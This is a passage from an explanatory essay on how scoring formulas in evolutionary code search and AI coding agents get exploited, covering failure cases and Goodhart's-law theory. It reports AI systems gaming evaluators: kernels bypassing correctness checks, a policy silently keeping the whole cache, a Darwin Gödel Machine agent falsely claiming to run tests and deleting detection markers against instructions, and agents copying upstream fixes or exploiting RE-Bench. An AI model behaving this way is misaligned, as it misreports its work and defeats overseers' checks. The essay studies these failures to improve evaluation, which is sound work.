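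The score ranges for wrong and correct programs must not overlap, but they easily can. If speed is scored as negative latency in milliseconds, a correct program that takes 120 ms scores −120 and loses to a wrong program that scores 0.8 for passing four out of five tests. A similar problem can arise when the evaluator returns several metrics. The harness described above gives rejected programs "zero-valued performance scores", but zero is the best possible score when latency is scored as a negative number. Unless the system discards a rejected program before comparing scores, that program would lead on latency and earn a place on the Pareto front.

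The scores for failing and correct programs overlap slightly in the reward from *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026), which trains a model to turn ordinary code into programs for Nvidia chips. A program that doesn't compile gets −3. One that fails tests gets −2 times the fraction it fails, with no credit for speed. One that passes gets the base-2 logarithm of its speed-up, limited to between −0.5 and 4, minus a small penalty for unsteady running times. A program that fails one test in five therefore gets −0.4, while a correct program that runs at half the original speed gets at most −0.5.

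That may do little harm, since nobody wants a conversion that runs slower than the original. A larger problem is that the gate doesn't apply to a separate reward for code structure, which comes from a small model trained to recognise features of fast programs. Mahmud and colleagues add this reward to each candidate's total, so an incorrect program can still gain points for having those features.

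Another option is to replace the speed term with a few fixed reward levels. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives −1 to an incorrect kernel and 1 to a correct one. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel takes over 5% less time than the standard version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own compiler by that margin. Dai, Wu and colleagues report that this worked significantly better than rewarding the raw speed-up, which favoured easy tasks and gave outliers too much influence. In an evolutionary search, however, once a program reached 3, no faster program could outrank it.

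Like Deb's rules, partial credit below a gate helps only until correct programs become common. After that, a search that picks parents by score will rarely choose the block program. A team can reserve some parent slots for the best failing candidates, or try to repair them immediately. Mahmud and colleagues try repair, showing the model the failed tests and letting it revise each program up to five times. Repair suits language models because, unlike the random edits of genetic programming, they can use error messages.

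A gate can't catch an error that its tests miss, and the faulty merge sort at the start of this account would have passed one. Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* recommends building as many hard constraints as possible into code that the search cannot edit. In the sorting task, the evolved code could choose which two numbers to swap and fixed code could swap them, so no candidate could lose part of the list. The same page warns against narrowing the search too far, and this design would do so by excluding ordinary merge sort, which copies numbers into a second list and was the fastest correct method in the example.

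## How programs have satisfied the formula and missed the point

The faulty merge sort in the opening example was invented, but real searches have produced programs much like it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many of the older cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90 and published 32. They think evolution most often surprises its users by revealing a gap between what the users meant to select and what they did select. They chose the stories for being striking, so the collection shows what can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

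The cases are easier to compare when sorted by which part of the fitness function failed. In some, a term measured the wrong thing. In others, the terms were sound, but a rule was missing or the evaluator misapplied one.

### Performance terms: passing the tests without doing the job

GenProg, first described in 2009, uses genetic programming to repair bugs in existing C programs. It needs two kinds of test. Positive tests cover things the program already does correctly, and negative tests expose the bug. Its fitness function is

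fitness = a × positive tests passed + b × negative tests passed

with weights that make the negative tests count for at least as much as the positive ones. A program that doesn't compile scores zero, and the search stops at the first one that passes every test.

GenProg's repair of a bug in Microsoft's Zune music players shows how the weights affect the search. The players froze on 31 December 2008 because the code that converts a count of days into a year looped endlessly on the last day of a leap year. GenProg had five positive tests and two negative ones. An early variant passed one of the negative tests but broke four of the five positive ones. With weights of, say, a = 1 for positive tests and b = 10 for negative ones, this variant scores 11 and the original program scores 5, so the search keeps the variant. With equal weights of 1, the variant would score 2 against 5, and the search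 would probably drop it. A few generations later, further edits turned that variant into a correct repair.

The same tool failed on a sorting program. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted GenProg to repair a routine that sometimes left numbers out of order, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg bypassed the sorting code and made the program always return an empty list, which got a perfect score because it has no numbers out of order. No choice of a and b could have prevented this, since the program passed both kinds of test. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and a human asked to fix a sorting routine wouldn't make it always return an empty list.

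Less obvious errors can get through in the same way. GenProg's early repairs relied on only five or six positive tests each. Deleting a feature that crashes stops the crash, and the patch passes every test if no positive test uses that feature. In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the published patches from GenProg and two similar tools. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality, and some opened security holes. Most of the patches didn't even produce the right outputs on the tests used to select them, because the code that ran the tests had errors. The researchers then wrote a tool that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools.

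Sometimes it is unclear whether a high score is undeserved. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move an enormous distance away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. This counts as an exploit if the network's designers wanted a program that plays the game well, but not if they only wanted one that wins under the tournament's rules.

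### Efficiency terms: cheap by the wrong measure

One GenProg project limited the processor time a candidate could use, so that runaway programs wouldn't hold up the search. GenProg then evolved programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. The researchers had used processor time as a proxy for whether a program finishes. A limit on elapsed time, like SICA's 300 seconds, would have stopped these programs. Lehman and colleagues don't give the exact fix for each GenProg case, but they say that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs.

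Speed-up can also mislead because it depends on the baseline program as much as on the candidate. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks, each to write a kernel that runs faster than the PyTorch code supplied. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI evolved kernels for 200 of these tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they excluded the more than 80 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49×.

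One of the excluded tasks multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The PyTorch baseline treats the diagonal matrix as a full one. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that takes a billion multiplications, whereas scaling each row by its diagonal entry takes only a million. The evolved kernel scales the rows and runs 51 times as fast as the baseline. Its answer is correct and the shortcut is sensible, but the speedup mostly reflects the baseline's inefficiency.

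Another excluded task runs a slow calculation and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list in this task has only one number, so its share is always 1, whatever the calculation produces. The evolved kernel has the 1 written into it, so its recorded speed-up of 124× is useless to anyone who wants the calculation itself to run faster.

The exclusion rules also removed tasks whose outputs hardly varied with the input, or all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. A kernel that returns only zeros can pass tasks of the second kind if the test tolerates errors of 0.01. Lange and colleagues test each kernel in their new benchmark from several starting states and with several input configurations. The 1.49× figure isn't a clean estimate of the true speed-up on the original benchmark, though, because the excluded tasks also contained legitimate savings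 like the row scaling.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, also reports that some models write no kernel of their own and call PyTorch's existing high-level operations instead. The resulting program may be correct and its timing accurate, but the benchmark was meant to elicit new low-level code, and the original scoring had no rule that required it.

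*CacheCraft* is a clearer example, because its developers published the program, the score and the cause. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token in what engineers call the KV cache. With long prompts, this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself or more. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for shrinking it in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. CacheCraft evolves short programs, called policies, that choose which tokens' data to keep. The aim was to discard most of the cache while the model still answered correctly. The fitness function measured only the answers:

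fitness = 0.25 × S1 + 0.75 × S2

where S1 and S2 are scores on a smaller and a larger sample of RULER, a set of tests on long texts. The requested amount of compression was an instruction to the policy, and at first nothing in the evaluator checked that the policy had followed it.

Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full test with 88% of the cache supposedly removed, compared with 95.7 for the uncompressed model. Poudel and colleagues found the scores suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they kept all of them.

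The cause was that the language model's edit had dropped the five characters that shorten a list of token positions. The original code sorts the list so that the k highest-scoring tokens come last, then keeps only those k positions. Suppose five tokens score 3, 9, 1, 7 and 2, and the policy may keep two. The original returns the positions of 9 and 7, but the edited version returns all five positions. The surrounding code keeps every token on the list it receives, so it keeps all five.

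| Policy, asked to discard 88% of the cache | Score as first reported | Score with the cut restored |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 | – |
| Evolved policy, second run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Evolved policy, fourth run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| CacheCraft's best working policy | 84.6 | – |
| AdaSnapKV, designed by hand | 70.6 | – |

With the cut restored, both policies did worse than AdaSnapKV, an existing method, so the exploit had hidden that neither run had found anything useful. The exploit was also close to the best possible answer to the problem as written. Discarding data usually lowers accuracy, so a formula that rewards accuracy and ignores memory favours keeping everything. The developers added a hard gate. A policy that picks individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number of different positions, or the evaluator treats its output as invalid, whatever its accuracy.

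The same fault appeared in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. At round 1,073 the leading policy scored about 91 on both samples, close to CacheCraft's best. At round 1,264 a new leader scored about 96 on both, the same as with no compression. Its code had lost the same cut, this time in a function that the starting program's comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve, the open-source system that ran the search, didn't enforce those marks, and its standard prompt didn't mention them. The search then replaced the genuine policy with the one that kept everything, but Poudel and colleagues report the earlier program as the run's result.

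A missing rule also undermined a load balancer. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary systems on ten problems in computer systems research. One concerned language models that are divided into many "experts", each of which processes some of the tokens. A balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics chips to put them on. Half of its score came from its own speed and half from

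balance = average load per chip / highest load on any chip

which equals 1 when all chips carry the same load. One program achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.

An invented example shows how this can raise the score. Four chips hold one expert each, with loads of 90, 50, 40 and 20. The average is 50 and the maximum 90, so the balance is 0.56. Suppose the balancer drops every expert except the third and puts a copy of it on each chip. Its load splits into four parts of 10, and the balance rises to a perfect 1. No chip can process the other 160 units of work, but the formula doesn't count them. Cheng and colleagues added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. Real improvement was also possible, since the best balancer they report takes 1.51 ms, compared with 19.5 ms for an unpublished version from a leading AI lab, at about the same balance.

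In another of their problems, the search had to plan cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. One program cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. The cost term was accurate, and so was the timing of the earlier schedule that covered only 3 of 300 transactions, but both scores should also have required the work to be complete.

### Evaluators that gave the wrong answer

A formula with the right terms and rules can still fail if the evaluator checks them only approximately, as with the positivity checks that Georgiev and colleagues reported. Suppose a function must be positive from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function 0.1 + cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1.1 at every one of those points, but it drops to −0.9 at the ten midpoints between them. Georgiev and colleagues also mention a weakness in evaluators that relied on cheap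 language models, whose answers were unreliable.

In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used a simulator to evolve control programs for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised strong forces on the aircraft and the pilot. Near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. Some of them braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The evaluator therefore recorded the most dangerous landings as the gentlest. The penalty was sensible, but a larger weight on it would have changed nothing because the recorded force was zero.

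In other cases, the candidate program altered something the evaluator relied on. One program-repair experiment scored candidates by how closely their output matched target text stored in files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs received perfect scores at the same time. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the test code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others, so selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones.

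Cheng and colleagues describe a similar problem in a search for programs that assign AI models to graphics chips. Each chip had a memory limit, but the limit was a variable in the same file as the code being evolved. One program removed the variable, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit. The researchers had let the language model rewrite the whole file, which they report made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot than when the model could edit only marked sections.

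*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it, so that an evaluator checking the list's length would get whatever number the candidate program was written to return. A language model reviewed each experiment for known loopholes before it started. The study found this useful, but new loopholes still commonly appeared during the search. The mathematicians usually ran a short trial, looked at what had gone wrong, corrected the set-up and started again.

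The best-known case in this group is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing kernels. The company announced it in February 2025 and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. Sakana AI said in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The check was a hard gate, but it gave no protection against kernels that could bypass it. The company's later work on the same problem, the study by Lange and colleagues, uses stricter tests.

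The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent introduced earlier, sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of unit tests, when it had not. To stop this, Zhang and colleagues put markers in the logs of genuine tool use and scored each agent with a function that used the markers to detect false claims. Some agents made real progress, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the detector with nothing to find, even though the researchers had told the system not to change them. Judged by its score alone, that agent appeared to have solved the problem. The researchers discovered what it had done by reading its code and its history of changes.

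### Searches that stumble and models that can read

GenProg has no access to the contents of its tests, only to the resulting score and a record of which statements run during each test. It concentrates its edits on statements that only the negative tests reach, where it deletes a statement, swaps two, or copies one from elsewhere in the same program. It then keeps the variants that pass more tests. It arrived at the loophole of returning an empty list through trial and error. Because deletion is one of its three basic edits, producing a program that does less always takes only a few edits.

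Undirected search can produce behaviour that looks calculated. The computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To separate two effects of mutation, he wanted to prevent copying speed from increasing. After each mutation, his system measured the new organism's speed in a separate test environment and removed the organism if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

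Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Some organisms began randomly skipping the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent during the experiment. The organisms couldn't reason about being tested, but the mutations that survived were the ones that happened to hide their speed from the test.

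A language model can write an exploit in one edit that random changes would be very unlikely to produce, because it has learned from a great deal of code, including test code, and may also be able to read the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* attributes the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's exploits to its use of a language model, and an exploit such as redefining the length of a list is unlikely to come from a random error.

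But many exploits in model-written code may be accidents. CacheCraft's missing cut is a slip any programmer might make. The 1,500-round run used a medium-sized model with its reasoning turned off, and nobody had told it which code was off limits. Selection would have favoured the faulty program whether or not the model understood what it had done. The finished code usually doesn't show whether an exploit was deliberate, so records of what the model read and did before making the change are better evidence.

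CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined logs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that several self-improving systems use as a score. Its tasks are real bugs that the software's maintainers have since fixed. The agents had internet access so that they could install packages, and some used it to look at newer versions of the code, which contained the fix. The benchmark was meant to measure the ability to fix bugs, but its tests can't distinguish a fix that an agent worked out from one that it copied.

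*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts an earlier finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment on research engineering tasks. The task most open to exploitation was to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model. None of these agents was part of an evolutionary search, but the newest searches use similar agents to write candidate programs.

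Sometimes the people running a search have to give the model this kind of access. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a language model improves the code around another model. It can read the expected answers, the scores and the records of earlier attempts because it needs them to work out why an attempt failed. The same access would let it pass answers to the agent it is improving, so each agent under test receives a fixed copy of its own code and a version of the task without answers or scoring fields. The researchers also had to control another form of hacking, evasion of their safeguard on retrieving information.

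## Why optimising a written objective drifts from what was meant

Many of these failures are cases of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, spending may rise and fall with the money supply for years, but once a government tries to steer spending by controlling the money supply, banks and borrowers adapt, and the link weakens. The most quoted wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern.

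The faulty merge sort fits Goodhart's original sense well. Among sorting routines that people write, those whose output is in order nearly always return the right numbers too. That regularity made "outputs in order" a plausible proxy, but the regularity broke down when a search began to select for ordered output.

### Four forms of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal. These four often occur together.

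In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true value plus an error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a lucky error. In the earlier timing example, all 100 programs were equally fast, and the apparent winner led only because of such an error.

In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal among ordinary candidates but not among the extreme ones that a search can reach. Shorter functions may well be easier to read when people write them, but a search that rewards only brevity will end up with one-letter names and a dozen steps crammed into a line. Sometimes the relationship changes abruptly at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. The simulated aircraft landings crossed such a boundary when the recorded braking force rolled over to zero.

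The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it a good indicator. Careful programmers tend to write more tests and fewer bugs, so the number of tests in a project may predict its reliability. A search rewarded for the number of tests can add hundreds that check whether 1 equals 1, without fixing any bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned score may come to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. In the plainest cases, an action sets the proxy directly. In one, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct outputs, and every candidate then got full marks.

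In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals acts on the proxy. Random mutations have no goals, so classical genetic programming rarely fits this description, even when its results look deliberate. A language model that reads the evaluator's code and writes a program to get past its checks fits much better. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* ruled this form out for its own experiments because the models were too weak, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Coding agents have since looked up official fixes and exploited their test environments.

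*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) further distinguishes between an agent that shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures and one that also makes its output harder to evaluate, for instance by writing code too convoluted for a reviewing model to follow. The paper's account of the second behaviour is an unproven conjecture.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than of the agents searching against it. This fits the first three forms well, since they require no intent. It fits the adversarial form less well, because an evaluator that is adequate against one model may be useless against another that can read it.

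### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each candidate's true value and its measurement error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is their sum:

proxy = true value + error

The variances add up to 2, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the best of 10 candidates has an expected proxy of 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that, and the winner's expected true value is 1.09.

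| Candidates | Winner's proxy | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's score exceeds its true quality by 1.09 points with 10 candidates and by 2.29 with 1,000. But its true quality also rises with more candidates, staying at about 71% of what a perfect measurement would have found. In this case, more search still produces better programs, even though the winning score becomes a less reliable measure of their quality.

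Larger errors slow the improvement. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the true value accounts for a tenth of the proxy's variance, and the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected true value of 1.03. Averaging nine independent measurements of each candidate brings the error's standard deviation back to 1 and the winner's expected true value back to 2.29.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right, because a correction can fix the estimates without changing which candidate wins. Halving every proxy in the example gives an unbiased estimate of each candidate's true value but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search still misses the best candidate. The correction changes the choice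 only when some measurements are noisier than others. A program measured at 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one measured at 4 with an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of 0.8, so the program with the lower score is the better choice.

Besides exaggerating gains, noise can make harmful edits look like improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses loops that keep any edit with a higher measured score than the current version. Suppose every edit lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. An edit passes if the error adds more than 2 points, which happens about 16% of the time. The average edit that passes appears to raise accuracy by about 1 point but actually lowers it by 2. With four independent edits per round, the chance that at least one passes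 is about 50%, so the loop loses about 1 point per round on average while recording every edit it keeps as a gain.

Hu and Tang prove that this drift occurs if all edits are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test items. Their experiments, in which language models rewrote their own instructions, came close to the first condition. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current version, depending on the setting. When the same 16 test items were reused, final scores on them were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen items. With 256 reused items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. However, accuracy declined only in exploratory runs, not in a pre-registered study. Reusing test items may offer some protection, because a version that scored well on them by luck is hard to replace.

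### When the errors have heavy tails

The steady gains in the table depend on how rare large errors are. In a normal distribution, a value above 4 standard deviations is about 700 times as rare as one above 2, and a value above 8 is about 50 billion times as rare as one above 4. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If that probability is 1/x³, for example, doubling x makes the event only 8 times as rare, however large x is.

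The most likely explanation of a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, a proxy score of 10 most probably comes from a true value near 5 and an error near 5, since either one reaching 10 alone would be far rarer. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a single enormous error is the more likely cause, and the score is then almost no evidence of the program's true value.

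In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a search that accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold, assuming that error and true value are independent. They prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value instead returns to the average of all candidates. A heavy-tailed error does not have this effect if the true value has the same distribution, because each then contributes half of the expected score.

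Exploits can easily produce a heavy tail. In the next table, true values and ordinary errors are as before, but one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a flaw in the timing code, whatever its true value. The flaw adds a bonus larger than any ordinary difference between programs, and the bonuses vary so widely that when two candidates trigger it, the one with the larger bonus scores higher.

| Candidates | Chance that any triggers the flaw | Winner's expected true value |
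|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The flaw hardly matters with up to 100 candidates, so a team that tested its set-up at that scale would probably miss it. With 10,000 candidates, the search does no better than picking a program at random.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that light tails alone don't guarantee good results without it. In their counterexample, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the scores of all others are exact. The error averages zero at every true value. Yet a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre candidate with a lucky error, because a true value of 8 is much rarer than an error of that size. As the threshold rises, the expected true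 value therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the noisy candidates, those with true values near 1 are the most likely to pass a very high threshold.)

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to ordinary software, in which the true value has an upper limit, as the share of tests passed does. If the errors in the scores are independent and normal, the true value of the candidate with the highest score among N approaches that limit as N grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average. Choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random if bad candidates have the most variable errors, even when those errors are normal. Broken programs may well have the most variable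 errors, since they can crash early or skip work, which can distort a timing in either direction.

A standard accuracy figure can miss this problem. In one of their simulations, the proxy ranked pairs of candidates correctly about 83% of the time, but heavy selection still made the result worse. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a defect confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while barely affecting the average. When Gui and colleagues examined public pools of 32 answers per prompt, scored by learned reward models, such failures were rare, but all of them were in code generation. Those pools are too small to show what happens in evolutionary searches, which often try thousands of candidates.

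Lighter-tailed errors can sometimes do more harm than heavier-tailed ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and construct an example in which large errors occur with low true values. Selection then drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. They also describe a "benign" form of Goodhart's law, in which the true value and the error are both normal and the true value varies more. As selection gets stronger, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but the true value keeps rising. A small difference in score between two leading programs then gives little reason to prefer either.

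### Omitted terms and weights of zero

Errors of this kind make the formula measure a quality less accurately. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when the formula leaves a quality out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A machine receives a fixed objective that covers only some of the attributes and increases with each one it covers. The machine keeps raising the objective until it reaches or approaches the highest possible value.

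If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome isn't always bad, since the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute may be acceptable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is disastrous. The first is that any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimisation eventually leaves utility below any given level, however low.

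An omitted term is the same as a term with a weight of zero, and the effect of a zero weight is easiest to see as the end of a series. Suppose a program's speed and safety can add up to at most 10, where negative safety stands for expected damage. The team's true utility is 4√speed + safety, so extra speed is worth less and less. The search maximises

F = 4√speed + w × safety

which matches the true utility only when w = 1. For any positive w, the highest score is at a speed of 4/w².

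| Weight on safety | Speed | Safety | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 64 | −54 | −22 |
| 0.1 | 400 | −390 | −310 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit to the loss |

With a weight of zero, a search that starts at a speed of 1 and a safety of 9 first raises true utility from 13 to 14. True utility is back at 13 when speed reaches 9, and it keeps falling as speed rises further. A short trial run would therefore have looked like a success. The theorem covers only complete omission, but in this example a weight that is too small does similar, though lesser, harm.

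For code, the shared constraint is the assumption most open to doubt. Programs often contain waste that can be removed without sacrificing anything else. Replacing bubble sort with merge sort, for example, makes a routine faster without making it less correct, readable or safe. The search has to sacrifice something only when such improvements run out, so an omitted term may do no harm in a short search but a lot in a long one. The floor also matters, because if a hard gate rejects every program below a certain level of safety, the search can't trade away more safety than the gate allows.

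The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising it to include the attributes that matter most at each point can get steady improvement, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change things too quickly between revisions. AlphaEvolve users do something similar when they adjust their weights between trial runs.

### Proxies that no search could exploit

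It would be useful to know whether a proxy could be imperfect and still safe under any amount of search. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true value(π) > true value(π′)

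A proxy is unhackable if a rise in the proxy can never accompany a fall in the true value. Cases where either one stays the same don't count against it.

A proxy can leave something out and still pass this test. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because the ignored room can at most cancel out a difference in the other two. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets 2 points from those rooms and only 1 from the attic.

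Such safe omissions are fragile. Suppose programs A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0 and 0. With only these three to choose from, the proxy never ranks a worse program above a better one. Now add a fourth program that runs A half the time and C the other half. Its expected proxy score is 0.5 and its expected true value is 1.5. It scores higher than B on the proxy but has a lower true value, so the proxy is now hackable.

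Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for settings with finitely many situations and actions. If the available policies include a region in which every action probability can vary a little in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same value. The result covers the set of all policies, the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best score, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so restricting the search to good or predictable behaviour doesn't help.

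For finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in these settings, they prove instead that there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this proof by adding a condition to exclude a degenerate case. Deterministic programs below a fixed length also form a finite set, so the impossibility result doesn't directly apply to a fitness function for code. But the existence result is of little practical use, because the proof constructs the unhackable proxy from the true objective, and a team that could write down the true objective wouldn't need a proxy.

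*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result from scoring formulas to simulators. A search may have exactly the right objective but test its candidates in a slightly inaccurate simulation. On large policy sets, the simulation will then put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks every policy as reality does or ranks them all equal. Even for a finite set, there may be no useful imperfect simulator that avoids these reversals. This is relevant to every evaluator that uses a simulated processor, road network or aircraft.

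A single reversed pair may be harmless, though, if no search reaches it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition excludes nearly every proxy people would use in practice. They require only that the proxy and the true objective correlate under a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before optimisation. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

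Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulation with a few automated cars among human drivers. The true objective is short commutes, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because the two go together when people drive normally. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited. The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as under the base policy. In all five environments the researchers tested, the proxy correlated with the true objective at first, but optimising it without restraint produced worse results than the base policy.

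The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about evolved code. Flawed tasks inflated the average speed-up of Sakana AI's evolved kernels. A search that ranks such kernels by the inflated figure may rank some slower kernels above faster ones, which would make its score hackable in the strict sense. If the chosen kernel is still faster than the original, this isn't hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

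Their definition also yields a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true value under the base policy, and measure each improvement in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

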